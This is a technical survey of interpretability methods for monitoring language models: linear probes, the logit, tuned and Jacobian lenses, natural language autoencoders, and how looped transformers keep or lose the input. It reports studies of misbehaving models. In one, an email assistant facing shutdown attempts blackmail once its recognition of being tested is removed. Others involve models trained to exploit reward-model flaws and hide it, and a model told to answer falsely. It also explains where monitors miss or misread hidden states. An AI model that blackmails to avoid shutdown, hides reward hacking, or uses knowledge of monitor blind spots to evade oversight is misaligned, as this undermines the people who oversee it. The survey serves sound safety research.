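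Low selectivity is harder to interpret. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task. The table returns the label that a word had in the training data and guesses the most common label for new words. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label covers 20% of cases (assumed figures), the table scores $1 - 0.05 \times 0.8 = 96\%$. The control task therefore partly measures how easily a probe can identify the word from the hidden state. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports this, because control accuracy dropped substantially when its probes read a model with random parameters, and it would have stayed the same if it depended only on the probe.

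Another option is to compare the probe with what simple features of the text already give away. Garg calls this the floor and sets the probe's score in relation to it:

$$\frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input. Garg sets it to 1 for published probes of language models. One set of those probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only short word sequences from the same conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the high accuracies don't show whether the model represents its users.

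Probes for truth did better. When Garg trained the text classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, its accuracy was 0.49, no better than chance. The published probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer, closing 94% of the gap between the text classifier and perfect accuracy. Wording alone can hardly explain that result. Garg's results are approximate because a better text classifier might score higher. Still, the comparison is easy to run, and a developer can use it to avoid building a monitor on hidden states when the text would be enough.

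A property that a probe finds in a middle layer is sometimes already present in the token's starting vector, which comes from a lookup table. According to *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), linear probes can read properties of a word's letters largely from this vector. Finding those properties in a middle layer therefore does not show that the layers after the lookup table helped produce them.

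### Decodable information that the network does not use

A probe can't show that the network uses the information it decodes, even if the probe is selective and beats every text baseline. Showing that requires an intervention on the hidden state $h$. If $v$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, then replacing $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)v$ removes the state's component along that direction. The researcher then runs the remaining layers as usual. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used this kind of removal to test how much a property mattered for a model's task, and found that its importance need not be correlated with how well a probe decodes it.

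The researcher can also put in a different value instead of removing the old one. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with birth years in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the name after layer 8. The next digit is the decade, so the model's probabilities for the ten digits give an expected decade. Emneby and colleagues then took a person born in, say, the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, and swapped a single component of the hidden state:

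$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{1920s} + \left(v \cdot h_{1980s} - v \cdot h_{1920s}\right) v$$

If $v$ is the direction the model uses for birth years, its answer should move towards the 1980s.

Three methods were used to choose $v$. Ordinary least squares finds the weights that best predict the birth year. Ridge regression does the same but penalises large weights. Distributed alignment search finds the direction whose swap has the best effect on the output, regardless of how well it predicts the birth year. All errors in the table are mean squared errors. The birth years have a variance of 1, and the last column is in squared decades.

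| Direction | Decoding error, all data | Decoding error, new prompts | Error after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | – | – | 13.7 |
| Least squares | 0.07 | 0.38 | 13.7 |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 0.28 | 7.1 |
| Alignment search | 0.69 | – | 6.4 |

The least-squares probe fitted its data best, but swapping along its direction had no more effect than doing nothing. The other two directions roughly halved the error. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the hidden states (the uncorrelated directions in which they vary), the weight is

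$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance with the birth year, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the hidden states in that direction, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction in which the states hardly vary can get a huge weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. Swapping along it then hardly moves the state.

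On Llama, testing on new prompts would have exposed the bad probe. Testing on new data did not expose it in a second experiment, which used a small four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. The least-squares probe decoded new data about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe (errors of 0.0004 and 0.005), but changing the state along the least-squares probe's directions had almost no effect on the output.

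The evidence from language models comes from a single 2023 model, and control over it was only partial. The best direction reduced the typical error from about 3.7 decades to 2.5. Emneby and colleagues also chose the strength of the ridge penalty by its effect in swaps, so the method still relies on interventions.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe closer to what a monitor might use. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly and examined a truth probe at layer 20. They split the hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each state as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. They ranked these features once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to each. Only 12 features appeared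 in the top 100 of both rankings.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the model's answer, the answer changed on 13% to 27% of the statements, depending on how many features they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. Some gap is expected because they selected the first group partly for its influence on the answer. The probe's own reading shifted by 24% when they removed the probe-only features and by 5% when they removed the shared ones. This is more worrying for monitoring, because the largest changes in the reading came with fewer changes in behaviour.

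A monitor can sometimes use information that the network doesn't. If an unused direction in the hidden states reliably accompanies deception, an alarm based on it is still correct. A monitor may even detect something that the model's answers miss. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), linear probes could locate an artificial disturbance of the hidden states even when the model gave the wrong location. But if the network doesn't rely on a direction, further training could change it without visibly changing behaviour, and the monitor would lose its signal.

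### Where in the network properties are easiest to decode

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth in image classifiers, whose last layer has to separate them linearly. The last layers of a language model have to predict the next token instead, which may make other properties harder to extract.

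The largest recent comparison is *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026). It covers more than 54,000 probe evaluations of nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. Probes did best 50% to 70% of the way through the network. But reading the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the end changed average accuracy by only −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points, from baselines between 55.5% and 61.5%.

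Odonnat and colleagues gained more, 2.0 to 3.5 points, by reading the vectors inside the layer at 60% depth, after the normalisation step that precedes the feed-forward block. Normalisation can make the information already in the vectors easier for a linear probe to use, although it can't add information about the text.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the token at each position. The probes were most accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle. Accuracy recovered somewhat in later layers, then declined near the end. Different prompts almost certainly still have different states in the middle layers, so the poor results there probably reflect how the network encodes the token rather than a loss of information.

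Rizwan and colleagues also found that performance on many tasks about meaning dipped at 40% to 60% depth and recovered in later layers. This is hard to reconcile with the range of depths that Odonnat and colleagues found best, even though the two studies used overlapping model families and related benchmarks. The studies used different tasks and read different vectors, and the differences between layers of the residual stream are small enough that these choices could change how the layers rank.

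A network can also compute an answer and then make it less accessible in later layers. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated usable information at each layer, with the model's own unembedding matrix as the decoder. The researchers gave models texts that contradicted what the models had learned in training, and measured how well each layer predicted the answer in the text. In Llama models, the middle layers generally did better than the last. In one example, the text supported "Google", which was the top candidate at layer 26, but the model answered "Apple".

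The best depth for reading properties relevant to monitoring varies widely. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports peaks between 40% and 90% of network depth. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC peaked at about 0.91 near layer 14. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes for the ethical framework behind a model's reasoning, such as utilitarianism. The probes did best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B, but 26 of Llama's layers and 14 of Qwen's were nearly as good as the best one. A monitor's developers therefore don't need to find the exact best layer, but a depth that works for one model may be far off for another.

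## Turning hidden states into words

A probe detects only the concept it was trained to find, so a probe for Italy can't reveal a plan to blackmail someone. Lenses can find contents that nobody thought to look for, because they use the hidden state to rank the model's whole vocabulary. So can methods that train a second language model to describe the hidden state in sentences.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

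The logit lens takes the state $h_\ell$ after a middle layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it were the last one, applying the model's own normalisation, unembedding matrix $W_U$ and softmax:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Each row of $W_U$ is the direction of one token, and a token scores highly if the state points in its direction. Yuan and colleagues used essentially this decoder to compare layers. The logit lens needs no training, and it often works because a direction that a middle layer writes into the residual stream can still be there at the end. But a middle layer might store "Italy" along some other direction, which later layers then convert into the token's direction in $W_U$, and in that case the logit lens gives the wrong word.

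The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the result match the model's final output on the same text as closely as possible. This goal doesn't suit a monitor well, because it rewards the lens for predicting the final answer as early as possible. For the boot riddle that answer is "the euro", but the monitor needs to detect the intermediate step, Italy.

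*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows this happening. One of its prompts requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". With layers numbered from 0 to 100, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens gave Mars in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input and so doesn't depend on the hidden state.

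### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a correction based on cause and effect. Suppose someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The final state at the same position, or at any later position $t'$, then changes by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) holds the derivative of every number in the final state with respect to every number in the earlier one. The Jacobian lens uses the average of these matrices over positions and prompts:

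$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The readout is

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

In the riddle, the content "Italy" pushes the output towards "euro". In other texts it might push the output towards "Rome" or "pasta". Averaging across many texts is meant to dilute these particular uses and leave what they share, a tendency to output "Italy" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues averaged across a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each.

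A network with two-number states shows the difference between the lenses. After the last layer, "boot" lies along $(1,0)$ and "Italy" along $(0,1)$. The state in a middle layer is $h = (1,0)$, and the later layers on average rotate states by 90 degrees:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Word | Score, logit lens | Score, Jacobian lens |
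|---|---|---|
| boot | 1 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 1 |

Normalisation changes nothing here because both vectors already have length one. The logit lens gives "boot" and the Jacobian lens gives "Italy", each with a softmax probability of 0.73. In this middle layer, $(1,0)$ is the direction for "Italy", although the same numbers would mean "boot" at the end. (The example doesn't determine the tuned lens, which depends on what the model outputs. If such states usually lead to "euro", training would map $(1,0)$ to "euro".)

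Averaging can also hide content whose effect depends strongly on context, so that it disappears from the readout even though it affects the output every time. For example, if the later layers rotated states 90 degrees to the left in half of all texts and 90 degrees to the right in the other half, the average matrix would be zero and every word would get the same score.

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts to compare the lenses. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On all six sets, the Jacobian lens gave that concept a high rank more often than the other two lenses did, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It still beat both when built from ten text sequences instead of a thousand. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as an advantage. They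 still call the logit lens very useful, and it needs the least setup.

### The J-space

Each token has its own direction at each layer, a row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so with enough of these directions one could build any hidden state whatsoever. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. The J-space is the set of vectors that are a sum of at most $k$ token directions with non-negative weights:

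$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

$k$ is usually 25 or less. For any hidden state, an algorithm looks for the closest such sum, which is the state's J-space component. The rest of the state lies outside J-space.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space had recognisable contents between about layers 38 and 92 on the scale of 100. Above that range, the lens mostly gave the next token. Below it, the words were noise, perhaps because there is nothing to put into words or because the lens fails there. An experiment without the lens also pointed to layer 38. In sentences with openings such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", Gurnee and colleagues replaced the starting vector of a country name with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In early layers, the hidden state shifted gradually as the blend changed. From about layer 38 on, it stayed close to one country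 or the other and jumped between them at a threshold.

About 25 token directions were typically active at once. They accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Much of the variance outside the J-space seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping, judging by the sparse-autoencoder features that did not line up with token directions.

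### Swapping one word for another

A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on what the model does. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the hidden state. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the directions for "spider" and "ant", and let $V$ be the matrix with these two columns. The coordinates $c = V^{\dagger}h$ measure how much of each the state contains ($V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse). If $\sigma$ exchanges the two coordinates, the new state is

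$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The swap turns a state with three units of "spider" and none of "ant" into one with none of "spider" and three of "ant", and leaves the part of the state perpendicular to both directions unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered "8" before the swap and "6" after it. Across 50 such prompts, the swap made the answer that fits the new concept the most likely one in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

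Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the directions of the answers, to test whether the "spider" direction might already contain a little of "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If the concept swap worked only in this way, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The concept swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

The researchers then computed a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged hidden states over prompts that imply the concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. Only about 10% to 15% of each vector's variance lay in the J-space. Across 90 prompts, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates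 at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the network uses what the lens detects. But it covers only tasks with a single missing step, and even on these, about three in ten swaps failed on the larger models. Another experiment swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in simple factual prompts. Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Swaps failed most often where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly. Numbers did worst, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because their directions in the lens are inaccurate.

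### Information that the lens does not show

Some tasks hardly depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates in all these tasks. A monitor could therefore read the word correctly but wrongly conclude that the model's next sentence depended on it.

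Conversely, a word's absence from the readout doesn't show that the model lacks the information or isn't using it. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed length, it broke its lines at about the right place, which requires tracking the number of characters, yet no numbers appeared in the readout. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might likewise bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it enough.

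The lens can still find things that are important for safety. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut the assistant down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these words, along with related directions, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. So recognising the test was one reason the model had behaved well, although it still declined to blackmail anyone in most runs after the removal. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning would also have found this recognition in most of the original runs.

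A ranking of single tokens also represents some concepts poorly. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words that someone has to connect. If the words are "user", "model" and "deceive", the ranking doesn't show who is deceiving whom.

### Asking a second model about the state

LatentQA, a method that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one language model to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The training data come from conversations in which an instruction reveals something about the later replies. For example, a user asks the model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The researchers record hidden states from the conversation and pair them with a question, such as how the assistant engages the user, and an answer that follows from the instruction. The model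 being trained learns to give this answer from the states and the question.

The method can learn only from cases where researchers already know what the states should contain. The question also gives the second model a hint, so the model may produce a plausible answer without using much information from the state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained such question-answering models on the LatentQA data in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Rewording a question raised or lowered the models' scores by up to 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one model invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers think their simple training recipe probably made both problems worse.

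### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, developed a method that needs no questions and no labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives a hidden state $h$ in place of a token's starting vector and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor $R$ sees only that description and tries to produce the original state from it. The error that training minimises is

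$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The idea is that a description from which one can rebuild the state must contain much of what the state contains. Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would need to keep in mind to predict the next token. The verbaliser learns to write these descriptions from the hidden state at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the state from the description.
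2. The verbaliser then writes its own descriptions of new states, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstructor comes close to the original. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the descriptions it receives. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from changing its way of writing too much.

The first stage is needed because the error measures only how accurate the reconstruction is. In some early runs without this stage, the verbaliser's text became gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving.

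Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average state. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The score was around 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second. Between a fifth and two fifths of the variance is therefore still missing. The J-space experiments show why this could matter, since there a part with 10% to 15% of a concept's variance did most of the causal work. A description could reach 0.8 and leave out exactly the part that a monitor needs.

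### How a fluent description can be wrong

For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description incorrectly included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* among the sources mentioned in the text. Such errors are common. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the descriptions against the original text, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, and many of the false claims were related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstruction improved.

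The error formula doesn't require a description to be true. If the verbaliser wrote "Japan" for every state that stands for Italy and "Italy" for every state that stands for Japan, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, it would rebuild every state perfectly from a false description. The first training stage makes such a complete swap unlikely, because both models start out using words in roughly their normal sense. Looser shifts in meaning are easier to imagine. For example, the name of one Korean source could come to stand for the whole subject, because the reconstructor can infer the region and period from it.

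Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code. When they shuffled the order of the points, paraphrased the text or translated it into French, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. The descriptions therefore probably don't carry much information in odd word choices or in the order of the points. However, the test would not detect the exchange of Italy and Japan, because translating the text into French would preserve the error.

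Another kind of error comes from the verbaliser's own knowledge. If the hidden state contains "boot" and "currency" but the network has not yet computed the country, the verbaliser might infer it and write "Italy". The description would then give the correct answer to the riddle, even though the hidden state does not contain it. Large probes have the same problem, and a verbaliser is far larger than any probe.

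Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring positions are more often true. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. Both findings come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check against that text, unlike a claim such as "the model suspects a test".

An intervention can test claims of that kind. The researcher edits the description and has the reconstructor turn both versions into states, then adds the difference to the model's real hidden state:

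$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the description of its state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout the description, then added the resulting difference to the model's state. The model switched to the new rhyme in about half of its attempts. The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that a second experiment avoids. The model's instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led it to give odd numbers much more often, even though the edit contained no numbers. But the setup was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to occur in the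 public version of the model.

### Tests before a monitor relies on a readout

The most basic way to check that a description depends on the hidden state is to give the lens or verbaliser a state from an unrelated prompt and see whether the description changes. This would expose a lens that mostly reflects its constant $b_\ell$, or a verbaliser that falls back on stock phrases. It wouldn't expose a verbaliser that identifies the text and infers the rest of its description from it. Detecting that requires changing the state while keeping the prompt the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in six evaluations by adding a vector for "this is a test" to Opus 4.6's hidden states, or subtracting it. The descriptions mentioned a test more often when the vector was added and less often when it was subtracted, even in evaluations where the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

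The words should also predict how the answer changes when someone replaces the concept they name with another, and a random change of the same size should not have that effect. The readout has to pass this test on the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch. For the Spanish passage, the readout contained the same word in both tasks, but it passed the test for naming an author and failed it for continuing the text.

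Researchers can test whether a method misses information by training a model to keep a secret, so that the information is certainly present. Both Anthropic teams examined models trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that they were doing so. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" or "bias" even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", and showed neither word in a comparison model without the secret. The logit lens missed both words. Natural language autoencoders also revealed the secret to an AI agent that had no access to the training data, but only when they read a layer just before the middle of the network. At two thirds of the depth, their descriptions mentioned individual flaws that the model exploited but not the general idea behind them. A developer who had tried only the later layer might have wrongly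 concluded that the model did not represent that general idea.

A monitor also has to keep false alarms rare over a whole conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. If a single description is wrong with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is

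$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand per position, checking 50 positions would flag about 5% of harmless transcripts, and checking 1,000 would flag 63%. In practice, 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts triggered the flag, both conversations about designing evaluations.

Sampling few positions reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing something. In the blackmail test, the 50 descriptions revealed the model's suspicion less often than its own written reasoning did. Even descriptions of positions right next to the sentence where the model stated its suspicion did not mention it. Describing every position is rarely practical because each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer before the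 usual unembedding step, so a monitor could run it at every position and generate full descriptions only where suspicious words appear, though this would leave anything the lens missed without a description.

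## What feeding the input back in does

An ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once per token. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, applies the same block of layers several times before it emits a token, which adds computation without adding parameters. Each application is one loop. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) classifies looping as recurrence in depth and separates it from designs that pass a state from one token to the next.

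A looped network applies the same transformation to its hidden state repeatedly, so after sixteen loops the state may contain little information about the prompt for a monitor to read. Many designs therefore use input re-injection, which feeds an encoding of the original input into every loop instead of only the first.

### The two update rules

Let $h_t$ be the hidden state after $t$ loops and $e$ the encoding of the input, which the network computes once. Without re-injection, the loop starts from the input and then works only on its own output:

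$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t), \qquad h_0 = e$$

With re-injection, every loop receives the input again:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, e)$$

```
without    input --> block --> block --> block --> output

with       start --> block --> block --> block --> output
                       ^         ^         ^
                       |         |         |
                     input     input     input
```

For the boot riddle, $e$ is thirteen vectors, one per token, and each goes back in at its own position. If these are the tokens' starting vectors, the position of "is" receives only the vector for "is", and attention has to fetch "boot" from the previous position again. If a few ordinary layers have processed the prompt first, the vector fed back at "is" may already contain information about the boot.

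The simplest example has a state that is a single number and a block that halves it. Without re-injection, an input $x$ shrinks to $0.5x$, $0.25x$ and so on. After 16 loops, $0.5^{16}x$ is left, or about $0.000015x$. With re-injection, the rule becomes

$$h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + x$$

Starting from zero, the state goes through $x$, $1.5x$ and $1.75x$ and settles at $2x$, because halving $2x$ and adding $x$ gives $2x$ again. If re-injection then stops, the state halves with every loop, falling first to $x$ and then to $0.5x$. So the input lasts in the state only as long as the network keeps supplying it.

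The starting state fades even with re-injection. From any start $h_0$, the state after $t$ loops is

$$h_t = 2x + 0.5^t\,(h_0 - 2x)$$

and the second term vanishes. Labovich proves a counterpart for looped transformers in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026). In the stable case, small changes to the starting state don't affect where the loop settles, but changes to the re-injected input do.

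Shrinking alone doesn't reduce mutual information, but a real block also adds other things to the state. Suppose a block halves the state and adds 1. After 16 loops, an input of 1 becomes 1.99998 and an input of −1 becomes 1.99995. A common 16-bit number format has steps of about 0.001 just below 2, so the computer stores both as 2, and no monitor can tell them apart. With re-injection, the state would settle at 4 for the first input and 0 for the second.

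### Fixed points

A state that a loop leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. Whether a loop without re-injection forgets its input depends on whether it is contracting, which means that it always brings two states closer together by at least some factor $\kappa$ below 1:

$$\lVert f(a) - f(b) \rVert \le \kappa\,\lVert a - b \rVert$$

If each loop contracts distances by a factor of at least $\kappa < 1$, the states of two different prompts are at most $\kappa^t$ times as far apart after $t$ loops as they were at the start. All prompts therefore converge to the same fixed point, which contains no information about the prompt. A loop that doesn't contract may preserve its input. In the extreme case, $f(h) = h$, the loop preserves the input completely because it does no computation.

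Re-injection lets a loop settle without losing the input, because each input now has its own map $f(\cdot, e)$, which can have its own fixed point. Two inputs can still share a fixed point, however. If the block's output doesn't depend on whatever distinguishes "boot" from "glove" in $e$, the loop settles at the same state for both riddles.

Each loop now computes its state from both the previous state and $e$, so a later state can contain information about the prompt that an earlier one had lost. The data processing inequality therefore limits a state's information about the prompt only to what $e$ and the starting state together contain.

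Bai, Kolter and Koltun built an architecture around fixed points in *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019). They considered a network that applies the same layer infinitely often and receives the input $x$ each time. If such a network is stable enough, its state approaches an equilibrium

$$z^* = f(z^*; x)$$

The computer can find the equilibrium without running the layers one after another. As *Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2020) explains, it can treat the equation as a root-finding problem and solve it with something like Newton's method. Training can also work from the equilibrium alone. A monitor can read the equilibrium, but the solver's intermediate guesses need not correspond to steps of a loop.

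The 2019 paper also proved that reusing one layer does not limit what a network can compute. Any ordinary deep network has an equivalent of the same depth that applies a single layer repeatedly, feeding the input back in each time. The equivalent network's hidden state has to be as wide as all the original hidden layers put together.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, used re-injection to solve a practical problem. They trained recurrent networks on small puzzles and ran them for longer on large ones. Beyond a certain number of iterations, the networks' behaviour degenerated, which the paper calls overthinking. To prevent this, they added a connection called recall, which keeps an explicit copy of the puzzle in memory so that it isn't lost as the network runs. Together with other changes, recall let a network trained on 9 × 9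 mazes solve 201 × 201 mazes by running longer.

*Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) compared the two update rules on linear regression problems. The transformer that received the input only at the start diverged quickly when run for more loops than in training. The paper's explanation is that the influence of the starting input fades and the result becomes unpredictable. The error curve alone doesn't establish this, because a state that grows without limit would also increase the error.

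### Huginn and Ouro

In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built the language model Huginn with re-injection, and Zhu and colleagues built Ouro without it. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) sort most looped language models into two families named after Huginn and Ouro.

| | Huginn | Ouro |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | Separate layers (the prelude) | None |
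| Starting state | Random numbers | The tokens' starting vectors |
| Repeated block | The middle layers | All layers |
| Input to every loop | Previous state and prelude output | Previous state |
| After the loop | Separate layers (the coda) | None |

Huginn's prelude turns the prompt into $e$. At the start of every loop, the network joins the state and $e$ into one vector of double length, and a learned matrix $W$ brings it back to normal length:

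$$h_{t+1} = R\left(W\,[h_t;\, e]\right)$$

$R$ stands for the repeated layers. Since the starting state is random, the answer can depend on the prompt only through its encoding $e$. When Wang and Reid replaced $e$ with another prompt's encoding partway through, Huginn switched to the other prompt's answer.

Ouro has to keep the prompt in the same state it uses for its calculations. The residual stream helps, because the starting vector stays in it until some layer removes it. Suppose every loop adds a vector as long as the starting vector and at right angles to everything already there. After 16 loops, the state is $\sqrt{17}$ times as long as the starting vector, so the starting vector is still $1/\sqrt{17}$, or about 24%, of the state's length, far more than the 0.0015% that would be left if each loop halved it.

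If the network normalises the state by rescaling it to its original length after every loop, the starting vector shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ each time, and after 16 loops only 1/256 of it is left, about 0.4%. Both Huginn and Ouro normalise the residual stream itself, but Ouro usually runs only four loops, which would leave a quarter in the same example.

### Which loops settle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models for 128 loops on 256 school maths problems and measured how far each state was from the final state. The three models that re-inject the input (Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model retrofitted with a loop) settled quickly, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

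The models that settled did so in a cycle. If the repeated block has four layers and the state after the fourth no longer changes from loop to loop, then the states after the first, second and third can't change either. But these four states can differ from one another, so the network keeps going through the same sequence. Blayney and colleagues also proved that attention patterns stabilise as the states do. A given layer therefore looks nearly the same in loop 20 as in loop 21, and a monitor gains little by reading both. In Ouro, by contrast, a probe trained on one loop isn't guaranteed to work on later ones.

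In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted a Huginn state as settled once each further loop changed it by less than 2%. Different tokens settled after different numbers of loops, and later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. A monitor that always reads the same loop will therefore get settled states at some positions and unsettled ones at others.

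Ouro differs from the other three models in more than re-injection, so Blayney and colleagues also tested untrained 12-layer networks with random parameters. They tried several kinds of normalisation, each with and without re-injection, using five random seeds for each combination. Most networks settled with re-injection and none did without it, but those with Ouro's type of normalisation remained unstable even with re-injection. With one type of normalisation and no re-injection, the state grew without limit but appeared to settle, because each loop's contribution became too small by comparison to change the state's direction much.

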